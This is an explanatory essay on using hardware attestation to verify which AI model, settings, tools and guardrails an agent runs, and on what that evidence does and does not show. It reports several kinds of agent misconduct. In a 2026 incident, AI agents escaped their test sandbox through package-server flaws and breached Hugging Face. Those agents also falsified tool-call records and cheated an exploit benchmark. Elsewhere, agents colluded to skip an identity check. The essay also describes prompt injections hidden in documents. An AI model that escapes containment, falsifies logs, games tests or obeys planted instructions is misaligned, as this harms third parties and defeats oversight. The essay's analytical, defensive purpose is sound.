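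Most of them would benefit if customers started to demand such records. OPAQUE sells a platform for running AI agents in TEEs, AMD and Intel sell the processors that sign the reports, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain those processors. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer and previously worked at Microsoft, where he created the open-source governance toolkit that Agent Manifest builds on. He proposes that anyone be able to produce records for free and that companies charge to vouch for them, much as certificate authorities do for websites. He acknowledges that this could concentrate power in a few companies, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest user.

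The Linux Foundation is meant to prevent that by governing TRACE neutrally. It is less clear who will lead the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

The only usage figure in the announcement is nearly 135,000 downloads from PyPI, the public library of Python packages, within ten weeks. Automated systems often download a package again each time they build or test a program, so the number of users could be far smaller. The downloads also don't show that anyone has produced a record on real hardware or that an auditor has relied on one.

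Other evidence is limited. OPAQUE (2026) reports "active engagements" with financial institutions, software companies and national AI projects, but these involve its commercial platform, and it names no customer. Siddique reports that the project's verifier correctly checked a genuine AMD report from Azure and a genuine Intel quote from Google Cloud. The project had not yet tested the TPM route in the same way, and he was still asking for accounts from people who had run the gateway on real workloads.

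TRACE may also face competition from within the IETF. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, and a machine could include these records in its attestation evidence. TRACE itself is also changing. The gateway's newer documentation already uses version 0.2, so a program that accepts only version 0.1 would reject the gateway's records. A company that adopts either format now should therefore also keep the original hardware reports and verdicts.

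## Identifying the model, its settings and its test results

A TRACE record can include a hash of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. But the agent's runtime supplies that hash, and the launch measurement that the chip signs often doesn't cover the weights. To enforce a rule that allows only the audited model, a program therefore also has to measure the weights when it loads them.

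### Weights that arrive after launch

If the operator puts the weights in the launch image, the launch measurement covers them. But weights are large, and a Nitro enclave keeps its image's files in memory because it has no disk of its own. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) report in *Attestable Audits* that an enclave can need memory several times the size of its image, so they send the weights and test data into the enclave after it has started. This also lets a provider publish the image for inspection without revealing the model.

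On Intel's SGX, whether an enclave's measurement covers the model's weights can depend on one line in a settings file. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside an enclave. If a file is listed as "trusted", Gramine includes its hash in the enclave's measurement and checks the file when the program reads it. The program can also read files listed as "allowed", but Gramine doesn't check them. If the operator lists the weights as an allowed file, anyone who controls the host can replace them without changing the enclave's measurement.

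### How a loader measures the weights

Suppose the clinic's agent uses a model that runs on the same TDX server. The loader in the launch image could measure the weights as follows:

1. The processor measures the launch image, including the loader, and the virtual machine starts.
2. The loader copies the weights from the disk into protected memory.
3. It hashes the copy in memory, which gives a digest w.
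4. It extends a run-time register with w.
5. It compares w with the digest of the audited model and accepts requests only if they match.

The loader has to hash the copy in memory because the host controls the disk. If the loader hashed the file on disk and then read it again, the host could swap the file between the two reads. Laminator avoids this by hashing each file as it reads it into memory.

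On AMD, w would have to go in the report's data field instead. The field has room for only two 256-bit digests, so the loader has to hash w together with the nonce and the connection's key. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also uses the data field, although its system runs on Intel TDX.

Step 5 isn't essential for the evidence, but without it a server with the wrong weights keeps answering requests until a verifier detects the mismatch. In Attestable Audits, the enclave shuts down if the digest doesn't match.

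The clinic has to trust the loader, because a loader could be written to hash the audited weights and then load different ones. The verifier therefore has to match the launch measurement to a loader whose code someone has examined. The kernel and the GPU driver also need checking, since either could alter the weights on their way to the GPU. Code that comes with a model could interfere with the loader, so Schnabl and colleagues run that code in a sandbox.

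In PAL\*M's tests, hashing the 15 GB model Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds. At the same speed, hashing the 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's speed tests would take about 24 minutes, assuming two bytes per parameter. A loader could shorten this by hashing several parts in parallel, and it needs to hash the model only once per start.

### Six changes to an audited model

Suppose an auditor has tested a model with digest w, and the clinic's rule requires w. The table shows what happens to the digest if the operator then makes one of six changes.

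| Change | Digest of the original weights file | Behaviour | What else the rule should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical copy | Same | Same, with the same settings | Nothing |
| Quantised copy | Replaced by a different digest | Usually similar | Proof of how the operator made the copy |
| Added fine-tuning adapter | Same | May change greatly | The adapter's digest, or confirmation that there is none |
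| Changed system prompt | Same | Changes | The prompt's digest |
| New tool | Same | The agent can take new actions | The list of tools |
| Different sampling settings | Same | Different wording and sometimes different answers | The settings |

A byte-identical copy has the digest w on any server and under any file name. But if someone saves the same numbers in another file format, the digest changes even though the model behaves the same, so the auditor and the operator have to agree on one format.

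A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, so its digest is completely different from the original's. Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 4-bit version got 56.2% of its valid answers right and the 8-bit version 57.5%. The 2-bit version lost accuracy mainly because it gave more invalid answers. A rule that accepts only w would exclude all three, although two of them might be good enough for the clinic.

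An adapter is the most dangerous case for such a rule. It is a small set of extra weights, usually in a separate file, that changes how the model behaves without altering the original file, so the digest is still w. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model, while controls outside the model may survive.

The last three changes don't alter the weights. Even sampling settings can affect a test score. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three processor set-ups and got MMLU scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, a difference they attribute to random sampling. Their listed settings include a fixed seed, which evidently didn't make the runs identical.

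The clinic could have the loader hash the weights, adapter, system prompt, tool list and settings into one digest, but then any change, even fixing a typo in the prompt, would block the agent. If the loader reported each item as a separate claim, the clinic could require w and no adapter, accept any of three approved prompts, and set a maximum sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are). The loader would have to report the temperature as a number, because a hash can't be checked against a limit.

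PAL\*M defines a proof for a single answer as covering the question, the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the answer, but not the sampling settings. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* includes a configuration among the inputs for a chat session, so a later version may cover sampling settings.

PAL\*M offers a proof of derivation for the quantised copy. A TEE carries out the conversion and signs the digests of the original model, the new model, the type of change and its settings. The clinic's rule could then accept any model with a proof that it was made from w by an approved method. The rule has to check the type of change, because PAL\*M uses the same kind of proof for fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model with a valid proof may have lost its safeguards.

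Attestable Audits has a similar step for quantised models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then deploy the full model and use the audit of the quantised copy as a valid approximation. But the proof confirms only that the copy was made from the full model. In their tests, the quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave and the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read at once.

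### Models behind a provider's interface

Many agents send each request over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers hold the model's weights. If the clinic's agent did this, the clinic's server could measure the agent's program but not the model.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a Nitro enclave runs a measured program containing a guardrail that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs. The developer's private agent loads later and is not part of the measurement. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and in one test the guardrail used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 the same way. The measurement in that test therefore covered the code that called the classifier, but not the classifier's weights.

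In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response, but it could not have detected a provider switching to a different model. The measured program can check that it has reached the provider's genuine server, and its code shows which model it requests by name. The provider could still answer with a quantised copy or a newer version under the same name. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside interfaces.

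To close this gap, the provider would have to attest its own servers. It would need to supply:

- evidence from the processor and GPUs that produced the answer;
- digests of the weights and settings, from a loader whose code outsiders can examine;
- a binding to the customer's connection or to the answer itself, such as H(w ‖ request ‖ answer).

Since the weights are secret, an auditor with access to them would have to confirm which model w belongs to.

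In September 2026, Ansari found that none of four major services (Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) offered attested inference through its interface. Amazon and Google rent out TEEs, but don't expose them through these model services. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that adding the feature would take two to three years. A certificate for each answer, tied to the request and the weights, would need perhaps five to ten years of research and development.

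Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. The signatures let each provider confirm that it generated the reasoning sent back to it, but customers can't use them to confirm which weights produced the answer.

Ansari's survey covers only those four services. Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure, with its public list of approved models and system prompts, comes closer to what the clinic needs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute attests its servers' software, but Apple doesn't mention the weights in its promise to publish that software. For now, a clinic that needs hardware evidence about its model would probably do best to run a model with downloadable weights on an attested server.

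### Tying a test score to a model

Even a perfect identity check shows only that the server runs the weights with digest w. The clinic may also want to know how those weights performed in a safety test. Amazon, OpenAI and Google have tools that test models and report scores, but Ansari found that none of them signs the results.

A property attestation links a model's digest to a result that a TEE has calculated. If one attestation shows that a model got a certain score and another shows that the same model produced a particular answer, a verifier can combine them.

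Attestable Audits describes a way to test a model when the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test questions. Both parties check an enclave's attestation document and encrypt their files with the public key it contains. The enclave then runs the test and publishes the overall score with a hash of the weights and a hash of the test code and data. When a user later sends a question, another enclave confirms that it has loaded the tested model before answering.

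The published text describes an attestation that ties the score to the model and the test, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. The signed data has to include the score as well, because otherwise someone could attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum tests summarization, MMLU tests knowledge, and ToxicChat tests whether the model produces toxic answers.

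| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores without an enclave | L40S GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| XSum, similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

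By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for the processor cores outside an enclave. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

Most of the delay comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. A large safety test would still be impractical on this set-up. Confidential GPUs remove much of the problem. On an H100, PAL\*M completed an MMLU test of the 15 GB version of Llama-3.1-8B in about eight to nine minutes, including the proof.

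The scheme also depends on the quality of the test. A user who sees only the hash of a secret test can't judge its questions, so the auditor and the regulator have to agree on the test beforehand.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

Laminator and PAL\*M, which come from overlapping research teams, extend this idea to other parts of a model's history. A script inside the TEE performs an operation, such as training or testing a model, and hashes the inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs a report covering those hashes. The verifier must also check that the script is allowed to make its claim, so Laminator's verifier keeps a list of the claims it accepts for each enclave measurement.

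Laminator runs on SGX without a GPU, and its tests used small models that classified census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. PAL\*M was designed for language models, whose training data may not fit in protected memory. The data stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training program reads records in random order. A hash chain like a TPM's would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes of the records together:

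digest = h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × … × h(record n ‖ n)

The multiplication is modulo a large prime, and the order doesn't affect the result. Each hash includes the record's position, so if the host supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 12, the digest changes. This took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record.

Laminator reports overhead, the extra time that proofs add, as a percentage of the time the task takes without them. PAL\*M reports it as a percentage of the total time including proofs, which gives a smaller figure. The table recalculates PAL\*M's figures by Laminator's method.

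| | Laminator | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 |
| Largest model tested | 14.7 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Statistics about the training data | 0.4% to 2% | 0.02% to 74% |
| Training | Up to 0.3% | 0.01% to 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.1% to 2% |
| Quantising | Not tested | 5% |
| Testing a model | Up to 0.35% | 0.1% to 13% |
| One answer | 40% to 3,955% | 84% to 198% |
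| A session of 50 questions | Not tested | 4% to 13% |

PAL\*M's overhead for data statistics, training and testing was highest when the data were kept on disk, and at most about 3% when they fit in protected memory. The 74% overhead would apply only once per dataset, since later users can rely on the same proof.

Proofs for single answers add a large overhead because both systems hash the whole model again each time. Laminator's overhead was 3,955%, but the proof took only 30 milliseconds. The percentage is high because the model answered in less than a millisecond. Laminator can also attest a signing key once and use it to sign each answer. The paper lists the overhead of this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%. A busy service would do better to hash the weights once, when it loads them, and then sign each answer with an attested key.

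Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust the hardware, but Asokan puts the time for a single language-model answer at about 13 minutes.

These proofs show that particular code ran on particular data. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person in the data. Laminator can confirm that the developer used the technique, but not that the code implements it correctly.

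### Certifying an agent's tools and data

A model's digest and test scores don't determine what an agent can do with the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that other systems should also be able to check which tools an agent may use, which classes of data it may read and what other limits apply. The paper calls this capability attestation.

A signed credential can list what its issuer allows an AI agent to do, but it doesn't show everything the agent's software is able to do. For example, an agent with a credential for reading appointment times might also hold a password that opens every patient's file.

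Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest measuring an agent's tools. If the agent receives a fixed set of tools when it starts, the launch measurement could include their code. One hardware report could then cover the agent's runtime, weights and tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this proposal speculative, and it wouldn't cover tools the agent adds later. For a tool on another company's server, the measurement could cover only the program that calls the tool.

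The measurement also depends on whoever approved the tools, since a signed tool can still contain a flaw. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a harder difficulty, which they call the composition problem. Suppose the clinic approves one tool that reads patient files and another that sends e-mail. Both are harmless alone, but together they let the agent send a patient's file to a stranger. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations, so nobody can review them all by hand. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose assessing the risk of each session's combination of tools, in addition to attesting each tool.

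The agent's own model shouldn't make that assessment. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip a required identity check, apparently because their language models treated the policy as negotiable. In the clinic, the gateway could instead enforce a fixed rule and refuse any session that includes both the patient files and e-mail, unless the e-mail tool can reach only addresses inside the clinic.

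## What a valid attestation shows about model behaviour

Suppose the clinic's server passes every check. The processor and GPU are genuine, the model's weights have the audited digest, and the system prompt, tool list and gateway rules match their approved versions. The clinic's director wants to conclude that the agent will behave acceptably.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. Removing the randomness wouldn't justify the director's conclusion either, because a model can give bad answers consistently.

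### From a valid report to acceptable behaviour

The director's argument has six premises:

1. The signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The measurements match approved software.
3. That software does what its reviewers think it does.
4. The weights are the ones the auditor tested.
5. The tests predict how the model behaves in use.
6. The inputs in use resemble those in the tests.

Attestation directly supports the premises about the key and the measurements. It supports the premise about the weights only if a measured loader hashes them, and the clinic can't arrange that for a model it accesses through a provider's interface.

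Attestation doesn't support the other three premises, and much of the doubt may be about those. Suppose the director gives each premise a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Perfect attestation that also covered the weights would make three of them certain and raise the chance to 0.9³, or about 73%. To raise it further, the clinic would have to review the software more closely or test the model better.

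An incident in July 2026 is a counterexample to each of these three premises. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In the first counterexample, the software doesn't do what its reviewers think. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access, and they got software packages through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used them to reach the internet. The flaws were in the genuine program, so its digest would have matched the reference value when the attack began.

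Tests can also fail to measure what they are meant to. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To pass, an agent has to obtain a secret code from the program it attacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents taking the test worked out how to calculate the codes without the intended attack. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these codes. An attested benchmark could therefore have produced a signed perfect score, correctly tied to the weights and the test, for a model that had only cheated.

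Finally, the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in the tests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same weights ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The clinic can require the digest of the tested prompt, but it can't fix in advance what patients and other doctors will write.

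### A fault in one letter in a thousand

Suppose the clinic's audited model has a hidden flaw. In one letter in 1,000, it gives a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms. The auditor tested the model on 500 letters. If the errors occur at random, the chance that the test revealed none of them is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so a careful auditor could easily have approved the model. At 480 letters a day, the agent would then draft about one letter with a wrong dose every two days.

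When a doctor notices the first one, the clinic requests new evidence from the server. The launch measurement is on the approved list, the weights' digest matches the audited one, and the prompt, tools and settings haven't changed. The flaw is in the weights the auditor tested, so the matching digest confirms that the flawed model is running. Bicakci makes the same point about AI-assisted grant evaluation, where a poorly trained model would produce "attestable but poor evaluations".

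The auditor would have needed about 3,000 letters for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Even then, the auditor might have missed a flaw that appears only with one rare phrase.

### Hidden instructions in a document

An agent can also go wrong because of something it reads. Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help a human panel score grant proposals. Applicants have an obvious reason to hide instructions to the model in their proposals, for example in white text, comments or a PDF's metadata.

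Before the model reads a proposal, a program removes everything a human reader couldn't see. It also searches for phrases that look like instructions and records what it finds. The model then runs in a TEE, which signs a bundle containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output. The bundle also includes measurements of the model and the scoring rubric.

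Suppose a hidden sentence remains after cleaning and raises a proposal's score from 60 to 90. The original file's hash matches the applicant's submission, and the cleaned text's hash matches the log. The model, rubric and prompt are the approved ones, and the output's hash matches the score of 90. Every check passes because the approved model did give this file that score.

The cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so the hardware doesn't measure it. An auditor has to rerun the program on the original file and compare the results. But the bundle records which file the model scored, so the applicant can't later swap in a clean copy. If the agency learns of a new way to hide text, it can search old proposals for text hidden that way.

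The same could happen at the clinic if a referral letter contained hidden instructions to e-mail another patient's file to a stranger. The letter is data, so reading it would not change the measurements of the model, prompt or tools. A system like KNOX, which fixes the permitted tool calls before the agent reads outside material, could block the e-mail. Without such a restriction, the agent could send it, and the evidence would still show an approved agent using an approved tool.

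### A guardrail that ran and missed

The clinic could add a filter that checks each letter before the agent sends it. Proof-of-Guardrail, the system by Jin and colleagues that runs a measured guardrail in a Nitro enclave, lets outsiders confirm that such a filter ran. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published image containing a small Linux system, the guardrail and a proxy.
2. The developer's private agent loads. The proxy is the only language model the agent can reach, so its inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through the guardrail.
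3. For each answer, the enclave requests an attestation document that includes H(request ‖ answer).
4. The user calculates the expected measurement from the published code, recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

A valid signature establishes that a given answer to a given request came from the published program, which includes the guardrail. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's own instructions. In the version for chat services such as Telegram, the hash covers only the answer. Someone could therefore present a short answer, such as "No", as the reply to a different question, and the proof would still be valid.

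Jin and colleagues compared the enclave with an ordinary server, using one guardrail that checks for unsafe content and another that checks facts.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks the content | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| The agent answers (content test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki checks the facts | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| The agent answers (fact test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

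The paper gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the average for the two content-test rows, but the average for all four rows is 30%. These figures are rough, because times varied widely between requests and the system called outside services for every model answer. Producing the attestation took about 98 milliseconds more, and checking it took 5.

The agent could run without an enclave on a machine that cost $0.0104 an hour, but the enclave needed one that cost $0.192, 18.5 times as much. Over a 30-day month, that is about $7.50 without the enclave and $138 with it, before charges for the models. The difference would matter to a hobbyist but probably not to a clinic.

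The guardrails' accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 identified only 54% of the unsafe items in the test. Of the items it classified as safe, 13% were unsafe. Loki did better, catching 81% of the false answers, but it also rejected 39% of the true ones.

Suppose the clinic's agent drafts a letter that reveals a patient's diagnosis to her employer, and the filter classifies it as safe. The filter's measurement matches the published code, the hash matches the letter, and the signature is valid. The proof is still correct, because the filter did check this letter.

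A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail and steer the agent towards harmful answers that the guardrail accepts. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that proof that a guardrail ran shouldn't be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and consider good practice, since most users can't judge the code themselves. They also suggest that developers supply agents only as text, because an agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave might get around the guardrail.

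### Bicakci's list of non-guarantees

Bicakci lists five things that remote attestation doesn't guarantee in grant evaluation. Most of them correspond to one of the six premises.

| Not guaranteed | What could go wrong | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A good model | The approved model scores proposals badly | The tests predict behaviour |
| A valid rubric | The scoring criteria favour certain styles of proposal | None |
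| Unbiased training data | The model prefers certain institutions or languages | The tests predict behaviour |
| Sound hardware | A powerful attacker uses an undisclosed flaw to forge reports | The signing key is genuine |
| Complete cleaning of documents | A new kind of hidden instruction reaches the model | The inputs resemble those tested |

All six premises could be true of a system with a bad rubric. The software would work as its reviewers expected and the tests would accurately predict its scores, but the scores would still be unfair. The agency decides what counts as acceptable, and attestation can show only that the agency applied the same standard to everyone. Applicants who object to the rubric have to challenge the agency's decision to adopt it.

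A hardware flaw is more serious for attestation itself, because it undermines one of the premises that a valid signature is supposed to establish.

### TRACE and the Hugging Face breach

When OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE in August, it cited the July incident as a reason for attested records. The company argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said TRACE makes it possible to prove what agents "actually did". Mahesh Wagh of AMD went further, saying TRACE gives organisations evidence of how their AI "behaved once in production".

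Records of the controls would probably have revealed little. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and a record showing them off would have matched that plan. The network restrictions were working. On 9 July they blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package server. A record could correctly have listed the restrictions as active while the agent was online.

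The case for better records of the agents' actions is stronger. Wijk and Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up on the package server. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators listed several gaps in their evidence, and attested records could have filled some of them.

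| Gap in the evidence | What attested records could have added |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | A time for each tool call, if the recorder had a reliable clock |
| Small parts missing from most transcripts | Proof that entries were missing, but not their content |
| Only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted | A comparison with hashes that an outsider already held |
| A possible small role for other models | A digest of the weights for each recorded run |
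| Tool calls that agents had falsified | The real calls, if the agents couldn't interfere with the recorder |
| Uncertainty about the agents' motives | Nothing beyond a reliable copy of their written reasoning |

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the machine had run another. If OpenAI's software had signed these transcripts, the false entries would have had valid signatures. To record the real commands, OpenAI would have needed a measured recorder outside the agents' sandbox, at the point where the commands ran.

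OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may describe different logs, and a separate signed record would have made it easier to tell.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face couldn't have identified the model from attested records held by OpenAI, because the agents had no reason to attach those records to an attack. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found the same stolen credentials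 and the name of OpenAI's package server in both investigations.

### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, another alert led them to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet through the new server the next day.

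Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. It could also have missed a signed record of the same activity, or failed to act on it.

Automatic enforcement might have shortened the first compromise. In late June, the agents installed scripts that ran inside the old package server. With suitable settings, Linux's file measurement could have recorded these scripts, and a rule could have disconnected the server when it reported an unknown digest. But on 8 July the agents reached the internet through flaws in the newly rebuilt server, whose measurements would probably have passed.

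A measurement check would have been most useful against a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, agents tricked the package server into storing their own software image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version. A loader that accepted only the approved digest would have rejected that version regardless of its name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substituted image, and this attack played no part in the breach of Hugging Face.

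OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring uses a program that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct to examine what the agents are trying to do, which a measurement of their software can't reveal.

The incident therefore supports OPAQUE's argument that investigators need more reliable records, but it gives much less support to the idea that TRACE would have prevented the breach.

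### Audits, investigations and liability

Knowing for certain what ran is still useful when the model's behaviour is in dispute. Suppose an applicant appeals against a low score for a grant proposal. With Bicakci's bundle, the appeal board can confirm that the agency used the approved model and rubric, that the model scored the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. It can then focus on whether the model judged the proposal well. Without the bundle, the board would have to take the agency's word on all of this.

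Investigators of an AI incident have similar questions. METR's list, reported by The Decoder, begins with the models involved, the conditions and the active safeguards. Attested records can help answer questions about these. The list also includes how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they tried to deceive people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators need transcripts and experiments to answer those questions, although attestation can help show that the transcripts are complete and that an experiment uses the same model.

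Records also matter for liability. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure.

Suppose a patient of the clinic takes a wrong dose because of one of the agent's letters. If the digest of the model's weights differs from the approved one, investigators would first ask who changed the model. If it matches, the operator can show that it ran the version the clinic had approved, and investigators would turn to the developer, the auditor and the clinic. Nobody could then plausibly claim that a different model had written the letter, though a court would still have to decide who was at fault.

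### Restrictions that don't depend on the model

Attestation is also more informative about a restriction outside the model than about the model itself. Suppose the clinic's gateway lets the agent email only addresses inside the clinic. If hidden text in a referral letter leads the agent to try to email a patient's file to a stranger, the gateway blocks the message whether the agent has a hidden flaw, has misunderstood the letter or is trying to cheat.

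To conclude that no file can leave by e-mail, the director needs a shorter argument:

1. The signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The measurements match the approved gateway and its rules.
3. The gateway does what its reviewers think it does.
4. All e-mail passes through the gateway.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's weights, its test results or the text it reads. It still depends on the premise about reviewers, but a gateway that compares addresses with a list is far easier to review than a language model with billions of weights. The clinic can test the gateway with thousands of forbidden addresses and expect it to refuse every one.

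The argument covers only one kind of harm. The agent can still write a wrong dose in a letter to a doctor inside the clinic, or reveal a patient's details to a colleague who shouldn't see them.

The fourth premise failed at OpenAI, where the network restrictions blocked the direct route but not the one through the package server. The clinic would have to check every service the agent can reach, even seemingly harmless ones such as a program that fetches images for letters.

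OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, one around each virtual machine and one in the wider cluster. If both layers produced attestation evidence, a key service could withhold the key to a model's weights until the rules in both layers matched the approved ones. An outside evaluator could then confirm that both layers were in place before a dangerous test began.

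## Evidence for regulators when the operator holds the machine

An evaluator who checks OpenAI's network controls in this way relies on reports from machines that OpenAI owns, and a regulator who checks an operator's model is in the same position. The reports are useful only if the operator can't tamper with the chips that sign them. But an owner can open the server, work on the chips for as long as necessary and buy a second server to practise on.

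Manufacturers designed server TEEs for customers such as a hospital that rents a server and wants to keep the cloud provider from reading its files. The provider would gain little from reading them and could lose many customers. The most likely attacker is a dishonest employee, whom locked cages and security cameras can often stop. But an operator that runs its own data centre controls the cages and cameras. A state under inspection as part of a treaty may also have intelligence services and influence over chip makers.

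An operator who wants to deceive a regulator needs only a signing key that the regulator accepts, and that key may come from any machine of the right type. The operator can then sign a report that names the audited model while running another one. Stealing the hospital's files, by contrast, requires breaking into the server that holds them.

### Monitoring without reading conversations

Enforcing limits on AI use by reading people's conversations with AI systems would amount to mass surveillance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites warnings that even monitoring computing power can expose private and commercial information, and that oppressive governments could misuse registries of chips.

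In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that TEEs can let an auditor check the software that handles conversations instead of reading the conversations. That software could pass every request through a safety classifier, confirm that the user is allowed to use a restricted model, and log only a summary of each task. A second protected system, with its own privacy rules, would review flagged conversations. The same method could show that a government isn't using an AI system for surveillance. Z wrote the essay as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

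She also thinks regulators wouldn't have to make companies build an inspection system from nothing, because an auditor could use much the same check that customers of commercial services already use. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the company Tinfoil run private AI services in TEEs, and their customers' software checks attestation before it sends any data.

However, companies gain little by defending such a service against a state. Gloria Z expects an attacker to look first for neglected steps, such as a key that nobody revoked or a signature check that does nothing. She also cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed in its audit of WhatsApp's design the danger of settings that the measurement doesn't cover. An owner who can use such a setting to switch off a safety filter doesn't need to attack the chip.

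Attestation doesn't show whether a rule is good, so a government could also use the scheme to enforce a classifier that flags criticism of its ministers. The scheme therefore protects users only if outsiders can read the software and object to it. Both privacy and accurate reporting depend on the TEE, so an owner who breaks it may be able to read the conversations and deceive the auditor.

### Four attacks on server memory

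Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that exploit physical access to a server's memory. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory.

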